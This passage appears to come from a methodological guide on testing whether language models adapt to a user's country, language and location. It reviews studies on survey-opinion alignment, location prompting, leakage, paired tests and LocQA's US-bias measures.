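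The percentages a model states usually come closest to the survey results. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 92 questions from three surveys, without telling the models whose opinions to give. Across five models, stated percentages averaged 80.1 out of 100 for alignment, compared with 64.0 for repeated sampling and 64.1 for sampling with the question reworded each time.

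Part of this gap arises because Kambhatla and colleagues drew only five answers per question, so every share was a multiple of 20 per cent. With five draws, even a model that answered at exactly the residents' rates would average only about 86 in the 60/30/10 country. Most of the gap remains unexplained. Meister and colleagues call it a "knowledge-to-simulation gap", meaning that a model can describe how a group's opinions divide but fail to reproduce that division when it answers.

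Stated percentages therefore measure the model's information about a country, while repeated sampling measures the answers users will get. A model may correctly state that 60 per cent of a country's people agree with something and still answer "agree" in 100 conversations out of 100. When asking for percentages, testers should also name the population, because otherwise the model has to infer whose opinions they want.

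Kambhatla and colleagues also fitted a statistical correction that moved the models' percentages closer to the survey's. With this correction, all three methods averaged about 85, and one to ten questions with known survey results were often enough to fit it. The correction is useful for estimating opinion, but it hides the model's uncorrected answers, which are what users get.

### Naming the country

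*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) tested three ways of naming a country in a prompt. It gave four models 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic with Jordan and Spanish with Mexico. One prompt told the model that the user was from the country ("I am from Jordan"), another told it to answer as if it were from there, and a third asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. A fourth prompt used the local language without naming a country.

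The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the survey, compared with asking the same question in English without naming a country. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number in the table means the answers moved further from the survey.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
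| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three ways of naming the country. The gains are modest. GPT-5.4's average distance fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270.

The design limits how far the distance could fall, because the researchers collected only one answer per question and prompt. In the 60/30/10 country, the best single answer, "agree", still has a scaled distance of 0.25. On an ordered scale, the best single answer is always the median resident's. The test therefore shows whether a model can identify a typical resident's answer, but not whether it can estimate how divided the country is. In every prompt, the researchers also told the model to choose the option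 closest to "your view" if it was unsure, which conflicts with a request to predict someone else's view.

The models did best on large, well-known differences. Predictions improved most for Jordan with three of the four models. Questions about religion were the easiest, while those about trust in institutions and views of democracy were much harder. For Britain, Canada and the United States, prediction barely helped GPT-5.4 and made Qwen's answers worse. Three smaller models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi speakers did no better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting opinion in their own regions.

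Refusals complicate the comparison between models. Gemini gave a usable answer to 79 per cent of the prediction prompts and GPT-5.4 to 97 per cent, so their averages don't cover the same questions.

### Changing the language

Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from the local language. They asked eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to state percentages for 144 World Values Survey questions. For ten countries where the survey had used a single language, they compared English prompts with prompts in that language. Prompting in the local language brought the models' percentages closer to the country's survey results in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons.

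Prompting in Chinese instead of English had a small but useful effect, raising the models' average alignment with China from 0.812 to 0.837. Telling the models in English to pretend to be Chinese had almost the same effect (0.836), and combining the two gave 0.859.

This seems to contradict Durmus and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues, who found little or no benefit from language alone. The difference in method may explain it, because the language of the question is a good clue to whose opinions the percentages should describe, but is less relevant when a model has to give its own answer. Liu and colleagues also didn't include Arabic or Hindi. *Multilingual != Multicultural*, which covers Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, reports no consistent link between how well models handle a language and how closely they match its speakers' opinions.

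### Answers that suit everyone a little

With English prompts and no country named, DeepSeek-R1's alignment was highest with the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and lowest with Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). But a country with moderate opinions is close to almost any moderate answer, so Liu and colleagues used the average of all the countries' distributions as a baseline. The model was about as close to the United States as this average was, but further from Chile than the average was.

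They suggest that the world average is also the ideal for a model to aim at. The average is a good baseline but a doubtful goal, because it may not match opinion in any country. For example, if nearly everyone in half of the world's countries supports something and nearly everyone in the other half opposes it, the average is an even split.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models also tend towards the centre of almost every scale when they answer for a named country, so their answers for different countries lie close together. If opinion splits 60/30/10 in one country and 10/30/60 in another, a model that gives equal shares for both scores 0.75 each time but misses the whole difference between the countries. Testers should check whether the model's answers differ between countries in the same direction as the residents' do.

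Testers also cannot assume that a model suits the country where it was built. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese open model with survey data from the three countries, using 63 descriptions of people by country, sex, age and education. No model did best on its own country, and the worst result for any model and country was that of the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, on Chinese people. The researchers then gave the Polish model extra training on the five groups it represented worst. Its answers for those groups improved, but its worst results were now for older Chinese people instead of older Americans. Testing only the groups targeted by the extra training would not have shown this change.

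### How opinions go together

A model can match the totals for every question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half of a country's people worship every week and half want shops to close on Sundays. If they are the same people, both are true of 50 per cent of the population. A model that simulates residents one question at a time could get both totals right but make the two answers unrelated, so that both are true of only 25 per cent of its simulated residents.

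Williams and colleagues tested for this kind of problem with 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including Germans, Latin Americans, women and conservatives. They drew 500 answers per question from a small model, Phi-3, after telling it to answer as a member of each group. They did the same with OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 further trained on Reddit posts from each group.

OpinionGPT came closer to the survey totals for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then looked at which pairs of questions had answers that rose and fell together, and compared the pattern in each model's answers with the pattern in the survey. The correlation between the patterns was 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.158 for the role-playing model, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the survey respondents.

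These correlations are between the average answers of the ten groups. They show that the models fail to reproduce how opinions vary together from group to group, but they don't directly measure how opinions combine within one person. Testing that would require each simulated person to answer the whole questionnaire, with the model able to see the earlier answers. Phi-3 is also far weaker than current models. The problem matters most to people who use models in place of surveys, and much less to a user who asks what people in Germany think about one issue.

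### Scores that move with the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested whether trivial changes to the questions alter the results. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that had survey results for 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options and had the models reply with either an option's number or its text.

These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two testers who used different formats could therefore reach different conclusions about which country a model leans towards. The researchers also found that agreement with a culture on some values was a poor guide to agreement on others, so a short questionnaire can't support a general claim that a model "thinks like" a particular nation.

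Liu and colleagues got steadier results. When they shuffled the options, each model's new alignment scores for countries had a correlation of at least 0.966 with its old ones. But they averaged over 144 questions, which evens out shifts on single questions, and a correlation stays high even if every country's score falls by the same amount. The two findings are compatible because the ranking of countries can be fairly stable even when the answer to any one question is not. Testers who run several formats should ignore differences between countries that are smaller than the differences between formats.

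### When the model picks the country

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) studied the distribution of countries that models choose when the choice is open. They wrote 1,320 questions on subjects from food to politics, such as "What traditional dances exist?", and translated them into 24 languages. In each prompt, they told the model to be brief and choose the place itself. Another model then identified the countries in the replies, with 98 per cent accuracy on a sample of 264.

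All eight models often chose countries where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43 per cent for Command R to 78 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Among the other countries, Japan and the United States came up far more often than any other. In English, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 replies.

Japan had 13,261 mentions overall and the United States had 9,518. The researchers didn't count mentions of a country in its own official languages, which is slightly unfair to the United States because models would be expected to mention it most in English. Japan still leads by 10,368 to 8,782 in the 22 languages that are official in neither country.

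The preference may come from the later stages of training. In English, base models, which have learned only to continue text, spread their choices more evenly than most versions also trained to follow instructions. With the OLMo models, whose developers publish the intermediate versions, the largest change came when the model first learned from example conversations. However, the researchers had to word the prompts differently for the base models, which could account for some of the change.

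To call a country over-chosen, testers need to know how often a model should choose it. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues measured how many countries the models named and how evenly the choices were spread, but had no human answers for comparison. An even spread would give Tuvalu as many mentions as India, which few people would consider ideal. Weighting by population would give Japan about 1.5 per cent of mentions. If the aim is to guess where the user lives, the fair baseline is where speakers of the language live, which would give Japan almost none of the English answers. Japan's 2,893 mentions are far too many by either of these last two standards.

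The best baseline would be answers from several hundred speakers of each language who were given the same instruction. They might well favour Japan too for questions about food or festivals, in which case the models would be copying a common human habit. Even so, an answer about Japan would not suit a user who wanted to know about dances at home. The study can't show how often users get such unsuitable answers, because ordinary users don't tell a chatbot to pick a country.

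### Predicting an opinion and adopting it

Someone who asks "What do people in Jordan think about couples living together before marriage?" wants a prediction, and the closer the answer is to a good survey, the better. A woman in Amman who asks "Should I move in with my boyfriend?" wants advice. A model could use the same survey to answer her, but people disagree about whether it should side with the majority. Durmus and colleagues make no claim about the ideal level of representation, and Wedgwood and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a closer match is better.

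The best argument for mirroring local opinion is that a model that doesn't adapt isn't neutral. If its usual answers are closest to American and western European opinion, people in Jordan get a foreign majority's views presented as neutral. Durmus and colleagues warn that this could make people's beliefs more alike around the world. Advice also has to work where the user lives, among relatives and employers who may share the majority's view.

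However, the person asking may belong to the minority. In the 60/30/10 country, a model that always gives the majority's answer matches the views of only six people in ten. Copying the whole distribution would be no better for individual users. Six in ten would get the answer that something is fine and one in ten that it isn't, purely by chance. Kambhatla and colleagues warn that any method that treats people as members of a group risks reducing them to that group.

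A majority can also be unjust. One Pew question in GlobalOpinionQA is whether men make better business executives than women. In a country where most people say yes, a model that gave the majority's answer might discourage a woman from applying for promotion. Survey results may also be misleading where people are afraid to speak freely or have heard only the government's side, as with the political answers that Waight and colleagues traced to state media.

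The arguments for mirroring mostly support telling users about local opinion, which a model can do without adopting that opinion. A good reply to the woman in Amman would mention that many people around her may disapprove and that this could affect her family and her housing, then help her weigh that against what she wants. It wouldn't tell her that moving in is wrong because most Jordanians think so, or assume that she agrees with them.

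In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, a model that gave the same opinion after "I am from Jordan" as before scored zero for that prompt. That is a poor result only if the user wanted to hear what other Jordanians think. Testers should therefore score predictions by their distance from survey results, and score advice against written criteria.

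## Telling the model where the user is and isolating the effect

Testers must decide how to tell the model where the user is. The method matters because a model may use a country named in the question but ignore the same country in a user profile. Testers also need comparisons that show whether the location changed the answer. A model that tells a user in Warsaw that people can buy beer at 18 may have used the location, or it may give everyone the same age.

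### Five ways to supply a location

The examples below are for a user in Warsaw who asks "How old do I have to be to buy beer?"

| Method | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Question text | "I live in Warsaw" before the question | Real users often leave this out |
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant for a user in Warsaw" | Other instructions in the prompt also affect the answer |
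| Profile block | "Location: Warsaw" in a short block above the user's message | The model may treat it as part of the request |
| Search-tool setting | Country "PL", city "Warsaw" | It may have no effect unless the model searches |
| Language alone | The question in Polish | Many Polish speakers live elsewhere |

Testers should change only the location between conditions, because other changes to the prompt can also affect the answer. For example, an instruction to give a single answer can make a model more likely to settle on one country.

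Developers who build apps on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can give the model a web search tool and set the user's approximate location. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* and Anthropic's *Web search tool* list the same four location fields, which are country, city, region and time zone. According to Anthropic, the setting localises search results. Anthropic also says that Claude searches for facts that may have changed but answers from memory when the facts are well established. Claude may therefore answer a question about the drinking age without searching, in which case the setting might make no difference. Testers should check whether the model searched before they conclude that it ignored the location.

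A model may be given a location even when the tester leaves the location setting out. In April 2026 a developer started a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Models are told the user is in the USA*, about a test with GPT-5.5. The model didn't know which country the user was in when asked. Once the developer attached the search tool without setting a location, the model answered that the user was probably in the United States, even when it hadn't searched. It quoted an instruction that gave the United States as the user's estimated location, and the data returned with the reply also listed that as the tool's location.

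One reply in the thread called this expected behaviour and recommended that developers set the location themselves. The developer, who didn't know where the app's users were, found that sending the setting without a country solved the problem. OpenAI's current guide doesn't mention a default location, so testers should check for one by asking "What country am I in?" before each run and reading the location in the returned data.

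A tester who misses this would measure the search tool's default instead of the model's. If Ceron and colleagues didn't set a location in WILDSEEK, the tool may have given GPT-5.4 a US location for every user, which might partly explain why the model gave more US-default replies with web search.

### Why a model and a product can differ

When testers use a developer interface, they choose most of what the model receives. An app adds its own system prompt and possibly details from earlier chats. It can also add the user's approximate location, which ChatGPT and Gemini seem to have had in Hart's test of crisis lines. If the same models had been tested through a developer interface with no location supplied, they might have defaulted to US crisis lines, which the apps' users in London would never see.

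A model may do very well when testers write "The user lives in the UK" in the system prompt, but that won't help users if the app never passes on their location.

Testers who want to compare models should use the developer interface with one fixed prompt, and those who want to know what users get should test the app. App testers should start each question in a new chat with memory off, and record the date, the app's version and the account's language and region settings. A VPN changes only the internet address the app sees, so the app may still get the real location from the phone or the account.

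### Separating the language from the stated country

A question in Turkish and the sentence "I live in Turkey" both suggest a location. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately, giving four conditions.

| | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | "Around here, what is the most common alcoholic drink?" | "I live in Turkey", then the question |
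| Turkish | The same question in Turkish | Both sentences in Turkish |

They did this for Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh. For the United States, they compared English questions with and without the country. The questions were about likely names, cities and customs, and some came from CulturalBench with the country removed. Each had two options, one of them American, such as rakı and whiskey for the drink in Turkey. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the options, and averaged the results.

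They call their main measure the explicit–implicit localization gap:

gap = score in English with the country stated − score in the local language with no country stated

The gap was 37 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 35 for Gemma 2 9B, 22 for Gemma 2 27B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B, so the larger model in each family had the smaller gap. The largest gap for any model and language was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali. Part of that gap may be a formatting problem, because Aya gave no valid answer to 11 to 18 per cent of questions without a stated country, depending on question type.

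The formula changes both the language and the stated country. If a model reads Bengali badly, the gap will be large even when stating the country makes no difference. To find the effect of stating the country, testers should compare two conditions in the same language, such as Turkish with and without "I live in Turkey".

Two options are also too few, because a model could score full marks for Turkey just by avoiding the American answer. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore ran a second version with five options, one from each country. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the right country's answer.

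| Country | Two options, not stated (%) | Two options, stated (%) | Five options, not stated (%) | Five options, stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 88.3 | 41.8 | 86.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 89.5 | 23.3 | 86.0 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 85.8 | 28.6 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 91.3 | 28.5 | 84.1 |
| United States | 59.9 | 89.5 | 21.9 | 84.8 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent with two options and 20 per cent with five. When asked in French with no country stated, Gemma did barely better than guessing, although it clearly knew most of the French answers. It was no better at choosing American answers in English, so these results show that it made little use of the language as a clue to the country, not that it defaulted to US answers. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that English is too widely used to point to the United States.

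When GPT-4o had no information about the user, it refused to answer 64 per cent of the questions about cities and 32 per cent of those about names, though somewhat fewer in the local languages. Refusing is a sensible response to "In which city do I most likely live?", so scoring refusals as wrong would make caution look like a failure to adapt.

Models could also use much smaller hints than "I live in Turkey". Putting a single local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", before the question greatly reduced the gap for every model and language. This is another reason to keep words like *brevete* out of neutral questions.

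### What stating the country does to stories

Stating the country also has a drawback, as it made replies from most of the tested models less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the models 24 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 replies to each, with and without the country. They measured how similar in meaning the replies to each prompt were, using a score on which identical texts get 1. Stating the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and by 0.025 to 0.031 for three other models. The rise for GPT-4o was only 0.007, which is small enough to be chance.

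GPT-4o also judged the replies to be more stereotyped when the model was told the user's country. It compared pairs of replies from Gemma 2 9B, one written with the country given and one without, and could call a tie. It picked the reply with the country given as more stereotyped in 40 per cent of comparisons in English and 13 to 22 per cent in the other languages. It picked the other reply about 1 per cent of the time. But it also more often rated the reply with the country given as more faithful to the culture, so a reader in that country might still prefer it. Nobody from the five countries judged the replies.

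All these models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering). The gap sizes are out of date, but testers can use the same four conditions with any model.

### Asking the same question for two places

A model can score well for one country without using the location if it gives that country's answer to everyone. Evaluators can detect this with a paired test, in which they ask the same question for two locales with different gold answers and check that the model gives the correct answer for each.

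LocalNewsQA, the news-based benchmark by Mukherjee and colleagues, has 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 countries. Of these, 17,000 name the place and test only knowledge. The other 1,700, 100 per country, omit the place, and the prompt supplies it separately. Each is paired with a second country where the answer is different. For example, one question asks what a full-day programme for four- and five-year-olds is probably called. The answer is "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States.

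GPT-5.4 wrote about 41,000 candidate questions, and the researchers kept those whose answers they could automatically match to sources. Three people checked a sample of 100 against the sources. The majority accepted all 50 questions that named the place and 46 of the 50 that didn't. They rejected three of the other four because the answer didn't clearly differ between the two countries. Such a pair penalises a model for not changing its answer when it doesn't need to. Because they checked only 50 questions that didn't name the place, the true share of sound pairs for this type of question could be anywhere from about 81 to 97 per cent.

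Mukherjee and colleagues score each pair in two ways. A pair is exact if the model ranks the right option first for both countries. For a margin switch, the model only has to score the first country's answer above the second's when the prompt gives the first country, and the reverse when it gives the second. Invented scores for the question "What is the emergency number?" make the difference clearer.

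| Place in the prompt | 911 | 999 | 000 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 15% | 35% | 40% | 10% |

This model passes the margin switch, because 911 ranks above 999 for the United States and 999 ranks above 911 for the United Kingdom. It fails the exact pair, because its top answer for the United Kingdom is Australia's 000. Margin switches are useful for detecting small effects in weak models, but a user in London needs the top answer to be 999.

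### Training with place labels

Mukherjee and colleagues used the paired test to check whether models use location better if their training text shows where each document comes from. They trained models from scratch on news articles, with the web address, country and continent above each article, and trained matching models on the same articles without these labels. The table shows the percentage of pairs with a margin switch.

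| Model size | No labels in the prompt | Labels in the prompt only | Labels in training and the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0 | 6.04 | 7.78 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0 | 21.36 | 24.13 |

Without labels, the prompts for the two countries are identical, so the model gives every option the same score both times and cannot switch answers. The zeros are therefore not evidence of what the models know. A rate above zero would have meant that something else in the prompts was indicating the country.

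Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a chatbot that isn't told the user's location says "18" half the time and "21" the other half, it will appear to switch correctly in a quarter of pairs by chance. Testers should therefore also send pairs of identical prompts and compare their switch rate with the rate for prompts that give different locations.

Training with labels added 1.74 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.77 at 3 billion. If the results came from separate sets of questions, the margins of error would be about 1.7 and 2.8 points, as large as the gains. The real margins are probably narrower because the models answered the same questions. However, the researchers trained each version only once, and another run might have given a different result.

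The researchers conclude that the benefit grows with model size. It does in percentage points, but as a share of the rate without labelled training, it fell from 29 per cent at the smaller size to 13 per cent at the larger. Also, only the larger models' prompt included an instruction to answer for the given country and "not a different country".

Supplying the place in the prompt had a much larger effect than training with labels. Qwen2.5 3B, which the researchers didn't train, switched answers in about 25 per cent of pairs once the prompt included the place, about as often as their own best model. Models with labels in both training and the prompt got both answers exactly right much less often, in only about 2 per cent of pairs at 1 billion parameters and 9 per cent at 3 billion. All these models are far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots, so the rates don't show how well those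 would do.

### Weak language skills or missing local knowledge

If a model does worse on questions about Greece in Greek than in English, it may be weak in Greek or unable to recall the local facts in that language. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by also asking general questions, which need no local knowledge, in both languages. These invented scores show how the method works.

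| | English | Greek | Greek minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 80% | 65% | −15 points |
| Questions about Greece | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

The first difference, which the researchers call GlobalGap, estimates how much weak Greek costs the model. The second, LocalGap, combines that cost with any advantage Greek gives in recalling facts about Greece. Subtracting the first from the second gives the KnowledgeGap:

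−5 − (−15) = +10 points

The model still does better in English, but switching to Greek lowers its score by 10 points less on local questions than on general ones. If it had scored 45 per cent on the local questions in Greek, the KnowledgeGap would be zero, and weak Greek could explain the whole drop.

A model can have a positive KnowledgeGap and still know little about Greece. A model that lacks the facts will do badly on the local questions in both languages, and the subtraction hides this. Testers should therefore publish all four scores.

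The two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty, which makes percentages hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. An S-shaped curve converts the ability minus the difficulty into the chance of a right answer. If all the questions in a set are equally hard, the fall from 80 to 65 per cent is 0.77 on the ability scale and the fall from 60 to 55 is 0.20, so the KnowledgeGap is about +0.56.

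Zhang and colleagues tested about 80 models in 13 languages. On general questions, every model in their main set did better in English than in any other language. The average difference was −0.79, enough to lower a score of 80 per cent to about 64. On local questions the results were mixed, with models usually doing better in Chinese and French than in English. The KnowledgeGap was positive for 98 per cent of model-language combinations. They conclude that models often recall local facts better in the local language, but that weak language skills hide this advantage.

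Translation could produce some of the same pattern. The general questions came from Global-MMLU, so the English versions are the originals. The local questions came from benchmarks in the local languages, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers the Greek score on general questions and the English score on local ones, and both changes raise the KnowledgeGap. A loss of 3 points on each set would produce a gap of +6 even if Greek had no real advantage. Native speakers removed poor translations, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

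The prompts for local questions named the country in both languages. The study therefore shows how language affects recall when the model is told the place, but not whether the model would have chosen that place itself.

### When the location appears where it shouldn't

Supplying a location can make answers worse when the task doesn't need one. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) tested five models for location leakage. They paired 100 open-ended requests with each of 193 countries, for 19,300 prompts, and supplied the country in a profile block, in the system prompt or in both. When asked for a metaphor about time and told the user was in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B compared time to a tide there.

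This table shows the percentage of replies that mentioned the user's country. With no location supplied, the figure was at most 0.04 per cent for every model.

| Model | System prompt | Profile block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7 | 14.1 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2 | 9.3 | 10.3 |

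Claude mentioned the user's country four times as often when the country was given in a profile block as when it was given in the system prompt. Results from a test that uses one method can therefore be badly wrong for a product that uses the other. The system prompt also told models to "avoid being generic", which may have led some of them to add local details.

One of the figures for Llama is doubtful. The paper reports 1,714 leaks for the profile block and a rate of 22.29 per cent over 19,300 samples, but 1,714 is only 8.9 per cent of 19,300. The counts and rates for the other two methods match. Either the count is wrong or it comes from a smaller sample of about 7,700. If the count and the sample size are both right, the profile block caused much less leakage than the system prompt did, not slightly more as the reported rate implies.

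Col and Chan counted a leak when a reply contained the country's name or any word of more than three letters from that name. The low rates when no location was given suggest that this rule rarely counts a reply by accident. It misses replies that mention only a city, such as a film plot set in Sydney for an Australian user. It can also affect comparisons between regions. Leakage was highest for Oceania, where the word "islands" alone counts as a leak for the Solomon Islands and the Marshall Islands.

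They also gave Llama a location that read "Unknown". They report leakage of 0.48 per cent with the profile block, 2.23 per cent with the system prompt and 2.86 per cent with both. These rates are 12 to 72 times the rate with no location. They conclude that the format of a profile causes leakage even when the profile names no real place.

But for this condition they counted replies containing the word "Unknown", while with no location they counted country names. Some replies treated the word as a place, such as one about a kingdom called Unknown. Others may have used it in its ordinary sense, as stories often do. A fair comparison would also count "unknown" in replies with no profile. Testers would have to count country names in both conditions to find out whether an empty profile makes a model mention real places.

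Mentioning the user's location is not always a fault. Col and Chan acknowledge that users often want local answers, and an Australian who asks for a film plot may enjoy one set in Sydney. Testers can avoid disputes over whether a mention is appropriate by using tasks where location clearly doesn't matter, such as the email-shortening control.

### A minimal set of conditions

Seven conditions are enough to separate the main explanations for a right or wrong answer. The examples use Warsaw, where people can buy beer at 18, and Chicago, where they have to be 21. The first condition names the place in the question, as LocQA did in one of its tests.

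| Condition | Example | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Place named in the question | "How old do you have to be to buy beer in Poland?", then the same for Chicago | The model doesn't know the answer |
| No location | "How old do I have to be to buy beer?" | The model would have given the local answer anyway |
| Location supplied the way the product does it, for two places | The same question with a Warsaw profile, then a Chicago one | The model gives everyone the same answer |
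| Local language, no location | The same question in Polish | The profile caused a change that the language alone would have caused |
| Local language, two locations | The question in Polish with each profile | The model follows the language and ignores the profile |
| Control question in both languages | "Does alcohol slow a driver's reactions?" | The model's Polish is too weak for the test |
| Task that needs no location, with and without a profile | "Shorten this email" | The model mentions the place whether or not it matters |

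Suppose a model passes the first condition and the control questions. In English it answers "18" with the Warsaw profile and "21" with the Chicago one, but in Polish it answers "18" with both. The model can give both ages and use a profile, so the Polish wording most likely outweighs the profile. This model would pass a test in English alone but give the wrong answer to a 19-year-old in Chicago who asks in Polish.

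## Scoring the answers

When a question doesn't state a location, the answer can be correct somewhere and still be wrong for the user. Scorers therefore have to judge at least whether the answer suits the user's location and which location the model seems to have assumed. LocQA, from Google Research, concentrates on the assumed location, and testers can learn as much from the weaknesses of its measures as from its results.

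### What LocQA contains

*Location Not Found* describes 44 questions in 12 languages. The researchers aimed to include every country where at least a million people speak one of the languages natively, which gave them 49 locales, each a pair of language and country. Three countries appear under two languages, so the locales cover 46 countries. Each question has one gold answer per locale, for a total of 2,156. Spanish has 20 of the locales, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each.

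More than half of the questions are about the state and public services, such as what the emergency number is. The rest are about holidays, law, leisure and the language itself, such as the usual word order in a sentence.

Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions and looked up the answers. They had to keep each answer brief, write it in the language of the question, and list every answer that applied without explaining where each one applied. "No answer" was acceptable, for example when a question asked about the first president of a country that has never had one. A second annotator checked every translation and answer, and the researchers then reviewed the whole set.

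Short answers are easy to match automatically, but they leave out the conditions that a fuller gold record would include.

### Two measures of bias

The first measure, US bias, is how often the US answer appears in a model's replies minus how often it is correct in the data. The researchers calculate it separately for each language other than English and then average the results.

US bias = observed − expected

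observed = (number of questions q for which M(q, L) includes U(q)) ÷ |Q|

expected = (number of pairs of q and c for which A(q, c) = U(q)) ÷ (|Q| × |C|)

Here L is the language, Q is the set of questions, C is the set of locales for that language, and |Q| and |C| are their sizes. M(q, L) is the set of answers in the model's reply to question q in language L, U(q) is the US answer, and A(q, c) is the gold answer for locale c.

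The second measure, regional bias, compares locales that share a language.

regional bias of c = (N(c) ÷ total N) ÷ (D(c) ÷ total D)

N(c) is the number of questions for which the model's reply includes the gold answer for locale c. D(c) is the number of locales in C, including c itself, that have the same gold answer as c, summed over all questions. The totals are sums over all locales in C. The model favours the locale if the result is above 1 and neglects it if the result is below 1. A model's overall score is the average distance from 1 within each language, averaged over the languages with more than one locale.

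D(c) accounts for locales sharing answers. A model that picked a locale at random for each question and gave that locale's answer would match common answers more often than rare ones, in proportion to D(c).

### A worked example with a shared answer

Suppose a test in Spanish has two questions and three locales. (LocQA also counts the United States as a Spanish-speaking locale, but this example leaves it out.) The replies are invented.

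| Question | US answer | Mexico | Colombia | Spain | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 911 | 911 | 123 | 112 | 911 |
| Household plug | Flat pins | Flat pins | Flat pins | Round pins | Flat pins |

The US answer appears in both replies, so observed is 1. It matches three of the six gold answers, so expected is 0.5 and the US bias is 0.5.

For regional bias, N is 2 for Mexico, 1 for Colombia and 0 for Spain, a total of 3. D is 3 for Mexico, 3 for Colombia and 2 for Spain, a total of 8. Mexico's regional bias is (2/3) ÷ (3/8), or 1.78. Colombia's is 0.89 and Spain's is 0.

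Each of the model's two answers fits both Mexico and the United States. Subtracting the expected rate reduces the effect of shared answers on the average, but it can't show which country the model assumed in a particular reply.

### What the 32 models did

The researchers gave each model only the question. On average, the US answer appeared in 50 per cent of non-English replies, compared with an expected 26 per cent, which gives a US bias of 0.24. The scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so the scores don't describe current models.

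The researchers also sorted the replies by how the US answer came in.

| Category | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the US answer alongside a correct local one | 17.5% | A question in Korean about the dialling code gets the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan |
| Selection: the option that matches the US, where several are valid | 8.7% | A question in Spanish about the emergency number gets "911" |
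| Erasure: the US answer in place of the local one | 6.5% | A question in French about when the constitution was signed gets the date of the US Constitution |
| Framing: an explicit comparison with the US | 1.4% | A question about Spanish verbs gets an answer for Spanish, with English for comparison |

In the remaining replies, about 16 per cent, the US answer was also the right local answer, such as a drinking age of 21 in Indonesia.

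Erasure is the clearest evidence of a US default, and it occurred in about one in 15 replies. Selection is weaker evidence, because 911 is also correct in Mexico and several other Spanish-speaking countries. Intrusion, the largest category, includes some good replies. The Korean example begins with a note that the code depends on the user's location and then labels each code with its country, which is a reasonable way to answer when the location is unknown.

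US bias also varied by topic, but the scores are hard to compare because each topic's highest possible score is 1 minus its expected rate. The last column below divides each score by that maximum, much as Cohen's kappa does for agreement.

| Topic | Observed | Expected | US bias | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 34% |
| Language | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 43% |
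| Holidays and calendar | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 37% |
| Leisure and culture | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 10% |
| Law | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 11% |

The state and country category has the highest US bias, but language ranks first after this adjustment. The figures for law and leisure come from only a few questions each.

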